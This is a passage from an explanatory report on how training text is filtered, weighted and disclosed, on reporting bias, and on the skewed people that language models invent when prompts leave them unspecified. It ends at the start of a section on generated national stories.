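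These effects are small, and all the characteristics in the analysis together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools even scored 1.5 points higher than private ones. But the effects add up, and OpenAI's use of the scores would have enlarged them. The estimates imply a gap of about 13 points between a school in a wholly rural county where 20% of nearby adults are graduates and one in a wholly urban county where 70% are graduates and local home values are eight times as high. Under OpenAI's formula, an article scoring 0.40 would have a 1.5% chance of inclusion, and one scoring 13 points higher, at 0.53, would have a 3.1% chance. If the original filter scored articles as the replica did, the share of students' writing that entered the training text would have been roughly twice as high for the urban school.

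Students' topics affected their scores more than where they lived. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. These results are compatible with the better scores of individuals in AboutMe, since a personal blog can score higher than a product catalogue but lower than a news report. The bias in these scores is unhelpful for anyone who wants to know what ordinary people would say, because people usually talk about their own lives, briefly and in the first person.

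One could defend the filter by arguing that it selects good writing, which happens to be commoner in some places. Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared its scores with other judgements of quality:

- Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets received the same range of scores.
- Essays from an English-language exam had scores that correlated only weakly, at 0.12, with the examiners' marks. The exam question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate did better than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience.
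- Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than self-published fiction.

The scores therefore measured how closely a text resembled news, encyclopedias and popular books. The schools were not a random sample, since they all used the same website template and schools too poor to run a newspaper could not appear.

Filters can also remove some dialects more often than others. When Google made C4, it removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, used software to estimate each page's dialect and found that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% in White-aligned English. Deas and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, examined 12 open training collections and found that African American English made up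 as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the filters they tested were also more likely to keep texts in mainstream white English. These figures measure the use of a dialect, not the number of its speakers who are represented, and many speakers write standard English in public. The figures suggest that training text includes some of what Black Americans write for a general audience but very little of how many of them talk to each other.

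More recent filters use different standards of quality. Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, a public collection from 2024, by having a language model rate the educational value of several hundred thousand pages. The company then trained a classifier on those ratings and used it to discard over 90% of the original text. DataComp-LM, another public project from 2024, trained its classifier on example instructions for chatbots and on popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Both standards favour clear explanation, so a school worksheet about the water cycle would presumably score higher than someone's account of their flooded kitchen.

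### Sources given extra weight

Developers can give a source more weight by repeating it in training. OpenAI published the figures for GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens drawn from a larger collection.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Times used on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, after filtering | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Reddit-linked pages | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
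| Books, larger collection | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| Books, smaller collection | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

The Reddit-linked pages made up 4% of the available text but 22% of the text used in training. A sentence on Wikipedia had nearly eight times the weight of one in the filtered Common Crawl text. The filter increased the difference, since a Common Crawl page scoring 0.5 had a 2.6% chance of passing it. If it passed, it was used 0.44 times on average, while a page with three upvotes on Reddit was used 2.9 times. The page with upvotes was therefore expected to be used about 250 times as often.

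These numbers describe a model from 2020, and developers have since disclosed less about their training text. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that OpenAI published the exact composition for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4. Anthropic described the training text of its Claude 4 models as a "proprietary mix" and listed the kinds of sources without their proportions. Meta, by contrast, reported in 2024 that about half of Llama 3's training tokens were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in languages other than English.

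If other developers use similar proportions, the most important contributors to training text have changed since GPT-3, and programmers, mathematicians and textbook authors now supply a great deal of it. This change may not have much effect on what a model writes about a family's Sunday, because proofs and code rarely describe family life.

### Web pages written by AI

Some of the text on the web is now written or edited with AI. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl with software that detects AI writing. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among those published after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the share was 35%. The overall share is lower because Common Crawl's snapshots contain many older pages.

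AI writing is most common on commercial sites. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org, and around 1% on .edu and .gov. A developer who favours university and government pages will therefore collect less AI writing than one who doesn't select by type of site.

A separate study by Dolezal and colleagues (2026) used material from the Internet Archive, a digital library that preserves old web pages. Pew Research Center reports in its account of the methods that the study found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites. This exactly matches Pew's own figure, but partly by coincidence, since Dolezal and colleagues counted websites and Pew counted pages. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in each Common Crawl sample gave a publication date. News articles and blog posts usually have dates, while many shop pages do not, so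 the share among all recent pages could be higher or lower.

Detection is also imperfect. The software flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and most of those were probably mistakes. Pew's researchers checked 62,370 pages with a commercial detector from the same company, Pangram, and the two programs agreed on 96% of them. Because the great majority of pages are human-written, the programs would agree on most of them by chance. Pew also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, as 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement. That value implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 90% of pages. The overall trend is much more reliable than the classification of any single page.

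An AI page doesn't add a new person's experience unless a user supplies it. If a model writes a travel blog without any facts from the user, the family holiday it describes is based on its training text, and so on people who had already published. Those people are counted again when a later model trains on the blog. But the detector scored AI involvement from 0 to 1 and flagged every page at 0.2 or above, so some of these pages are people's own accounts, written with a chatbot's help. Somebody who is not confident in written English may now publish a story they would once have kept to themselves, and that would add to coverage even if the style was the chatbot's.

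### What developers disclose

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. California has a similar law, AB 2013. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces such rules partly to researchers who campaigned for something like the nutrition label on food.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that companies must fill in. They have to:

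- choose one of three ranges for the amount of text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion
- describe the languages that the text covers
- name the large public datasets they used
- describe the pages they crawled, including geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics
- list the internet domains that make up the top 10% by amount of content
- state whether they trained on users' data or on text from other AI models

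The form does not require the exact mix of sources, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. Companies need to describe the national or demographic characteristics of the training text as a whole only if the information is "readily available", relevant and feasible to provide. Yet one stated purpose of the summaries is to help businesses that build on a model assess how diverse its data is.

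Companies were slow to comply. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported no meaningful summaries for the new flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The European Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. It can now seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the Commission's guidance, models released before August 2025 have another year to comply, so a missing summary is not always a breach.

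The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin keeps a public count of the training summaries that AI developers have published. When enforcement began, AIAL reported 39 summaries and judged that 20 more models needed one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its latest count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80 summaries found and 46 models without one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI have all filed summaries for at least some of their models. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer to have filed by early August, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since done so. The models still missing a summary include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

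In their public filings, the largest developers disclose little about who wrote their training text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, with "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages. It contains no percentages. In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as research repositories, legal resources and "community and general-interest sites". OpenAI also discloses that it trained the model on text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so it included some AI writing on purpose.

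Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists a few of the training text's languages, including Basque, Breton and Korean, but not how much text is in each. It omits the form's field for national, regional and demographic characteristics. It states that part of the text came from physical documents the company had acquired. In August, AIAL found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most developers cited Common Crawl without specifying which snapshots they had used, so outsiders cannot check which pages a model could have learned from.

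Even a fully completed form would not show who wrote the text. A list of domains might show that a developer used a lot of text from Reddit, but not whether teenagers or pensioners wrote it, or how few accounts produced most of it. The developers probably don't know either. Lucy and colleagues had to rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and found a role for only 78% of individuals and a country for only 63% of sites.

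Outsiders can learn more when a developer releases the text itself, because they can sample it and study who wrote it. Some of the highest grades on AIAL's list went to projects that do this, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, but few people use their models. Nobody outside the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can repeat the AboutMe study on the pages those companies' filters kept.

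## What people write down compared with what they live through

Even a representative sample of writers would give a distorted picture of ordinary life, because people choose what to write about. A family might spend 48 Sundays a year at home and go on a trip on the other 4. If they posted about 1% of the Sundays at home and half of the trips, they would average 0.48 posts a year about Sundays at home and 2 about trips. Trips would make up 8% of their Sundays but 81% of their posts. If every family lived and posted this way, a model trained on the posts would continue "On Sunday my family and I" with a trip about four times in five.

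Clues about who is writing can reduce the errors that come from an unrepresentative mix of authors, but not the errors that come from all the authors leaving out the same experiences.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term "reporting bias" for this gap between reality and its description in text. They were writing about programs that gathered general knowledge by counting statements, on the principle that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in more texts. They also recalled that Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its data on earlier times covered only famous people.

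### How often text mentions everyday events

Gordon and Van Durme looked up words and phrases in a count of about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,844,000 |
| inhaled | 985,000 |
| breathed | 725,000 |
| hugged | 610,000 |
| blinked | 391,000 |
| was late | 369,000 |
| exhaled | 169,000 |
| was on time | 24,000 |

"Murdered" occurred more often than "breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" combined, and people were described as late 15 times as often as on time. "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" were nearly 400 times as common as the equivalent phrases about spleens. The counts are crude because they cover only certain word forms and many of the murders are presumably fictional, but these flaws are too small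 to explain such large differences.

For travel, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with official US figures for 2006. The last column is their count of mentions divided by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4.3 million | 388,000 | 1.7 million | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,000 | 122,000 | 269,000 | 2.7 |
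| Plane | 83 | 80 million | 604,000 | 7,300 |

The web text also discusses crashes from other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing vehicles. By that measure, a plane crash received about 18,000 times as much attention as a car crash.

Gordon and Van Durme gave two reasons for such gaps. First, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, speakers try to say as much as their listeners need and no more. People don't write "the man with two legs", because readers assume he has them. Second, people prefer to write about what interests them, which doesn't depend only on how rare it is. A report on a forest fire counts the houses that burned down, however many there were, but leaves out the chipmunks. People don't mention an unusual scratch on someone's arm, because it doesn't matter. Different genres, such as sports pages and financial newspapers, also exaggerate different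 things. A developer therefore can't correct the text by giving every rare event less weight.

Text contains indirect evidence about ordinary life. "Both my legs hurt" implies that the writer has two legs. "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that crashes often hurt people, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day. A program that counts only explicit statements misses this evidence, but a language model has to predict these sentences, so it could learn what their writers took for granted.

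### Whether language models inherit the bias

Early evidence was discouraging. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three small models from 2018 and 2019. The models were given phrases such as "The person is" to complete, and their scores for 20 actions were compared with estimates of how often each happens in an American's lifetime. For example, an average person breathes about 660 million times, while murder accounts for about 1 in 229 deaths.

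The models' scores were further from real life than the raw word counts. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77. But the models sometimes reduced an exaggeration. In the word counts, being murdered was 8.5 times as common as breathing. BERT lowered this ratio to 2.5, while RoBERTa raised it to 9.7.

Shwartz and Choi also had models describe what happened next after an everyday event. When a man turned on a tap, GPT-2 sometimes wrote that water flowed out and once that his blood sprayed everywhere. When a man got a parking ticket, some versions of GPT-2 wrote that the police arrested him. Stories that mention a tap often do so because something is about to go wrong, so a good predictor of stories should reproduce their reporting bias, even if the continuations look absurd as forecasts. The bias becomes an error when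 a reader assumes the story shows normal life, or when someone asks the model what usually happens.

Writers rarely say that a banana is yellow, so "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google Books. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowd workers how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours. In Google Books, a colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as cars. The small language models they tested gave answers that matched the colours in text more closely than the colours people reported.

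Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger models. The table shows how often each method named the right colour for the 198 objects with only one typical colour. GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model, received five worked examples first. Size is the number of adjustable values in the model.

| Method | Size | Correct |
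|---|---|---|
| Commonest colour word in Google Books | | 44% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40% |
| RoBERTa | 0.3 billion | 43% |
| GPT-3, smaller version | 6.7 billion | 54% |
| GPT-3, largest version | 175 billion | 82% |
| PaLM, smallest version | 8 billion | 53% |
| PaLM, middle version | 62 billion | 73% |
| PaLM, largest version | 540 billion | 81% |

As the models grew, their answers came closer to people's judgements than to the word counts. Many of the remaining errors were debatable. Of ten PaLM errors that Liu and colleagues examined, only one was clearly wrong, an answer that picnic baskets are red. The wording of the test also affected the scores. Without the worked examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 71% and the largest PaLM only 53%.

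Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the improvement. Large models may have learned what "most" means, so that they complete "most bananas are" differently from "I ate a". Or they may have memorised longer passages that describe typical colours, which a count of two- and three-word phrases would miss. Either way, the result shows that a text-only model can learn facts that people seldom state. GPT-3 and PaLM are now old, and a current model would almost certainly name a banana's usual colour correctly.

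Colour is an easy case, because many children's books say that bananas are yellow. People so rarely have reason to state some other information that more text hardly helps a model learn it. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from pictures and their captions. Someone who photographs a crowd is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. In LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web, they estimated that 1.7% of captions gave a count of something visible, 0.2% placed the scene before or after an event, and 0.1% mentioned something that was absent. Training larger models on more of these captions improved their counting somewhat, but barely helped with absence and did not help with time.

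Kamath and colleagues then asked people to caption 100 photographs. Under ordinary instructions, 2% of the captions mentioned something absent and 2% related the scene to an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for such details, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. People had left the details out because nobody had asked for them, so developers can get some of this ordinary information by requesting it. Requiring longer captions did not have the same effect, as people mostly added more of the kinds of detail they already tended to include.

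A broader mix of writers did not help either. A model whose training included translated captions from other languages did worse on three of the four skills than one trained on English captions. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit these details. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one small model, but the result supports the idea that a representative sample of writers would omit them too.

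The newest models in the study date from 2024. The best of them, OpenAI's o1, scored 97% on questions about before and after and 65% on questions about absence. People answered both kinds perfectly. Neither this study nor the colour tests show how much reporting bias remains in the models of late 2026.

Reporting bias should most impair a model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, because newspapers report plenty of unlikely events but no impossible ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) reports results that fit this. The models tested nearly always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher", but they less consistently preferred "The nanny tutored the boy" to "The boy tutored the nanny".

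Base models can even rate an impossible event as more probable than a possible one when the impossible sentence contains related words. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of sentences, such as one in which an explorer gives a car a parking ticket and one in which a brake does. The second is impossible, but brakes have more to do with cars than explorers do. In the hardest set of such pairs, all 35 base models tested, including versions of Llama 3, gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. A base model's probability for an event therefore depends partly on which words tend to appear together, not only on what happens in the world.

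### Writing and conversation

People never write down most of what they say. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer argue in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, a 2026 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, that language models have very little access to unscripted conversation. Unlike writers, who can plan a sentence, delete it and try again, people who are talking interrupt each other, forget what they were saying and point at things instead of naming them.

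Models learn from film and television dialogue, which screenwriters write to hold an audience's attention. According to the essay, police dramas make up a quarter of prime-time programming. A model that learns about family dinners from scripts will mostly learn about dinners where someone makes a dramatic announcement.

People also tend to be harsher online than face to face, which psychologists call online disinhibition. Schneier and Palmer point out that an online quarrel stays on the page for years, while the phone call in which the two people made up leaves no trace. A model trained on such text could therefore underestimate how often quarrels end well. Historians have the same problem with ancient Rome. According to Schneier and Palmer's essay, Cicero wrote 10% of all surviving Latin, and his work contains 70% of the surviving uses of the word "republic", so the Romans may seem more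 preoccupied with their republic than they were.

This argument is plausible, but the essay does not measure how much speech the training text contains or compare a model's output with recorded conversations. It cites a study from the University of A Coruña that found that machine-generated language has a narrower vocabulary and range of sentence lengths than human speech. Newspaper articles would presumably differ from speech too, so this comparison can't show whether the difference comes from machine generation or from writing. The essay also describes ChatGPT answering "I hate Beth!" with reassurance, an offer to listen and a question, at greater length than a friend would. Post-training may explain that response.

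Some real speech reaches the web as transcripts. One reader of the essay mentioned court trials, but thought spontaneous speech would be hard to find on more than a few topics. At least one start-up pays people to record their phone calls for AI training, though Schneier and Palmer expect that doing this on a large scale would raise serious privacy concerns.

Adding more conversation to the training text would probably make it more ordinary, because people talk a lot about what to have for dinner and who is collecting the children. But it wouldn't remove reporting bias. Grice's observation was originally about conversation, and two people in the same kitchen have even less reason to state the obvious than a writer addressing strangers.

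### Characteristics that writers mention for a reason

Reporting bias could also affect which people a model describes. If writers mention someone's race or sexuality mainly when they think it is relevant or unusual, a model may learn to associate that characteristic too strongly with those situations.

Medical cases are a useful test because researchers know roughly who gets each disease. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models write 36,000 short descriptions of invented patients in the United States, with 1,000 from each model for each of 18 conditions. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, both from early 2025, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers compared the patients' race and sex with published figures for Americans who have the condition, which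 is a fairer standard than the make-up of the whole population.

The table shows the difference in percentage points between each group's share of the invented patients and its share of the real ones. It gives the median across the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
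| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |

o3-mini got at least one racial group's share wrong by more than 20 percentage points for 14 of the 18 conditions, and R1 did so for 16. The models also exaggerated the share of whichever sex was more common among real patients. Their ability to reason did not make their patients more representative than those of the older GPT-4. An earlier study by Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4's median excess of Black patients was smaller, at 15 points.

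R1 may have treated a group's higher risk of a disease as a larger share of the patients who have it. Suppose a disease is three times as common in a group that makes up 13% of the population as in everyone else. That group accounts for 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.87), or 31%, of the patients. A textbook can correctly call the disease "more common" in the group even though more than two thirds of patients belong to other groups. A model that always chose the most common kind of patient would not produce R1's results. For one condition, R1's share of Black patients was 81 percentage points too high, so Black people made up at most 19% of the real cases, and some other group must have been larger.

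R1's written reasoning fits this explanation. In a sample of 20 cases, Docking and colleagues found that the model justified its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in" and never cited actual percentages. They suggest that such reasoning may even strengthen a stereotype by bringing it up each time, but 20 cases are too few to establish that.

Another possible cause is how often medical texts mention race. If case reports state a patient's race mainly when the disease has a known link to it, the text will often identify Black patients with that disease but omit the race of many other patients. Docking and colleagues did not count mentions of race in any training text, so their results do not show that this happened. They suggest more generally that patterns in the training data may lead the models to write prototypical cases.

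The result for sexual orientation is more extreme. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to invent profiles of people, including their sexual orientation. When the prompt gave only a name, all four made the great majority of people gay, lesbian or bisexual, although most real people identify as heterosexual. GPT-4o-mini did this in 93% of 500 profiles with men's names and 89% of 500 with women's names.

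When the prompt stated that the person was a Baby Boomer (born in the two decades after the Second World War), GPT-4o-mini portrayed 98% of people as heterosexual, and the other three models portrayed everyone as heterosexual. When the prompt only hinted at that generation through a name, GPT-4o-mini portrayed 18% as heterosexual. Wang and colleagues attribute the Baby Boomer result to a shortage of training text in which older people identify as sexual minorities.

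The same reasoning might explain the other profiles. Biographers rarely mention that their subject is straight, so when a text states someone's orientation, it is often a minority one. But the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of post-training, which may have encouraged the models to include minorities. The models also described most of the people as politically liberal, which is hard to explain by writers leaving out what is ordinary.

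### How rational people are

Published research on decision-making has a reporting bias too. Journals publish many studies of the mistakes people make, but a study showing that people prefer $10 to $5 would not be worth publishing. One might expect a model trained on this research to make the same mistakes or to exaggerate them.

In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people imagined that they had received $1,000 and chose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most took the certain $500. When people imagined receiving $2,000 and chose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing, most took the gamble. But in both cases the choice was between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

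Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 questions from this kind of research to 12 models released up to 2024. Six questions concerned preferences, as in the example, and ten concerned beliefs, such as how to judge a probability from evidence. The more advanced models answered the preference questions more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six, while the older Claude 2 did so for one. But the more advanced models answered the belief questions more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly.

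The advanced models' answers resemble those of a person who feels about gains and losses much as most people do but is unusually good at statistics. This is similar to the finding that models have difficulty leaving out knowledge that the person they are simulating would lack. If a model also used its own answers to predict other people's, it would overestimate how well they weigh evidence. But Bini and colleagues asked the models for their own answers, and a model may well be able to predict that people would answer differently.

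Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, argue that research on human bias can push models towards the mistakes it describes. They studied loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Researchers express it as a number, λ, which is 1 for someone who weighs the two equally and 2 for someone who gives losses twice the weight. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed GPT-4o the abstract of one of three reviews of loss aversion research, then offered it a series of bets.

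| Abstract in the prompt | λ reported for people | λ in GPT-4o's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| None | | 1.09 |

A third review, which reported a λ of 1.31 for people, led to choices between these extremes. Qwen, an openly published Chinese model, showed the same pattern more weakly, with a λ of 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second. In a separate experiment with invented results, both models copied the results of a study of 43 people about as much as those of a study of 10,583. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about human biases can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" for language models.

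The experiment with the reviews is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Its prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that copied the abstract was partly following instructions. The study also varied only the prompt, not the training text. GPT-4o had almost certainly trained on many papers that describe people as strongly loss averse, yet its λ was only 1.09 when the prompt contained no abstract. Including an abstract about a bias in the prompt clearly affected the models' choices, but GPT-4o's result without one suggests that training on published research had not made it strongly loss averse by default.

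## The people and places a model supplies when none are specified

An unspecified prompt is a request for a person, patient, story or custom that doesn't identify the people involved. "Invent a patient with back pain" gives no age, sex or country, but the model has to supply some of these to write a convincing answer. Such prompts are the most direct test of a model's defaults, because they contain almost no clues about whose life to describe. Researchers typically send the same prompt hundreds of times and count how often each kind of person appears. They mostly test instruction-tuned models, so the counts reflect post-training as well as the training text.

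Whether the counts look skewed depends on what researchers compare them with. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 0.9% of people were White Irish. If a model invented 1,000 patients, about 9 White Irish patients would match the census, while an even split across the 11 ethnic groups in one common classification would require about 91. Hospital records would give a third figure, since illness is not spread evenly over the population. Researchers could also compare the counts with what users expect, and someone in Lagos who asks for "a patient" may well want a Nigerian one.

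### Patients in the United Kingdom

Medical schools have begun to use language models to invent patients for students to practise on. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and a 2024 OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4-mini (apparently GPT-4o mini) for 250 patients each. They specified that the patients lived in the UK but deliberately did not say who they should be.

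| | 2021 census | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 to 34 | 14% | 9% | 24% |
| 35 to 49 | 19% | 91% | 74% |
| 50 to 59 | 14% | 0% | 2% |
| 60 and over | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Male | 49% | 65% | 93% |

More than half the population belongs to age groups in which neither model produced any patients. Comparing the models' patients with the census understates the gap, because older people are ill more often than younger ones and so make up a larger share of real patients than of the population.

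GPT-4o mini named 186 of its patients John and gave 211 the surname Smith. It used nine different full names, while GPT-3.5 used 104. The name John is far less common than this among British people, both in life and in print. "John Smith" is a stock name for an invented person, so the models may have been continuing text that gives made-up examples, such as sample forms, rather than text that describes real patients.

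The results for ethnicity are much weaker because the models did not state it, so Veenhuizen and O'Malley inferred it from the patients' names. They used the Ethnicity Estimator, which calculates from 2011 census data how likely people with a given name are to belong to each of 11 groups. It classified 74.4% of GPT-3.5's patients as White British, the same share as in the census, and none as Asian or Black, although those groups make up nearly 13% of the population.

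A name is poor evidence for some of these groups. Many Black Caribbean people in Britain have English surnames, so the tool would probably count a Black Caribbean John Smith as White British. The absence of Black Caribbean patients could therefore come from the tool as well as from the model. The three groups that the tool did find account for only 93% of the patients. For GPT-4o mini, there were too few names for the tool to produce an estimate. The model may also never have assigned an ethnicity to a patient who consists only of a name, an age and a complaint.

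The researchers had an image generator draw the 18 most common patients from their names and ages, without specifying their appearance. None of the portraits showed obesity, tattoos, piercings or an unconventional hairstyle. A doctor might learn something from a patient's weight, so the absence of obesity matters for teaching even though no census records weight.

Some groups of simulated patients should be compared with the people who have the treatment, not with the census. Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, had four models from 2024 and 2025 write consultations for ten kinds of plastic surgery. All 40 patients were women between 25 and 65, and ten of them were called Maria. A largely female group would be realistic, because three of the ten operations were on the breast and women have most cosmetic surgery.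 But the list also included hand, nose and eyelid surgery, which many men have. The doctors varied more, with 22 women, 6 men and 14 whose sex the models didn't specify.

Three clinically trained raters nevertheless gave these consultations average realism scores above 4.5 out of 5. As with the disease descriptions that had too many Black patients, the problem appeared only when the researchers counted across the whole set.

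### Personas with a form to fill in

Researchers can ask a model to state a person's race and religion instead of guessing them from a name. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models the answers to a personality test and asked for a biography of the test-taker, along with details such as age, race, religion, politics and location. The test has 24 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you a worrier?", and none is about background. The researchers repeated the task ten times for each model, with 826 sets of answers each time.

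Models from all three companies tended to invent people with an average age between 28 and 32 who lived in a large American city, such as Chicago, New York or San Francisco. London was the only common location outside the United States. The people typically worked in fields that require a good education, such as finance, technology, design and research. No model invented a Muslim or Jewish person, although Muslims are about a quarter of humanity. The models differed on other characteristics.

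| Share of personas | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 91% | 26% | 88% | 0% | 22% |
| White | 89% | 99% | 62% | 100% | 99% |
| Agnostic | 91% | 85% | 99.9% | 23% | 37% |
| Christian | 4% | 13% | 0.1% | 76% | 61% |
| Politically centrist | 75% | 65% | 91% | 2% | 10% |
| Progressive | 16% | 35% | 9% | 65% | 37% |
| Conservative | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 33% | 43% |

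GPT-4o made 29% of its personas non-binary, and Claude made 35% of its personas Asian. The larger Llama model came close to the actual share of American adults who are Christian, about six in ten, but it badly overrepresented men, who made up more than three quarters of its personas.

The make-up of the web can't easily explain these differences, because all the developers draw on much the same web. In religion and politics, Meta's two Llama models resemble each other more than they resemble the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that the developers' choices in selecting text or in post-training matter, though five models are too few to be sure.

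The prompt did contain some clues, in the form of test answers. GPT-4o had produced these answers in an earlier study while simulating a group of Spanish university students, about 80% of them women, with an average age of around 19. None of these details appeared in the answers, and the models defaulted to Americans about ten years older.

Small clues also had large effects. Amidei and colleagues changed some of the answers to give everyone the highest score for "psychoticism", a scale with questions about, for example, whether marriage is old-fashioned and whether the person would take dangerous drugs. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude. The researchers know of no evidence that psychoticism and non-binary identity are linked in real people, and they warn that the models' association could make these identities look like a disorder.

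Defaults depend on the prompt as well as the model. In the study of invented profiles, which gave the models only a name, all four models made most people gay, lesbian or bisexual. Here, four of the five models made at least 96% of people heterosexual, and the fifth, GPT-4o, made 70% heterosexual. A figure from one experiment may therefore not hold for a prompt with different wording. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

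### Stories from 236 countries

A model also supplies what happens to people when the prompt doesn't specify it. Rettberg and Wigers asked GPT-4o mini to "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" and did the same for 235 other nationalities, generating 50 stories for each. Each prompt gave a nationality but no character, place or event.

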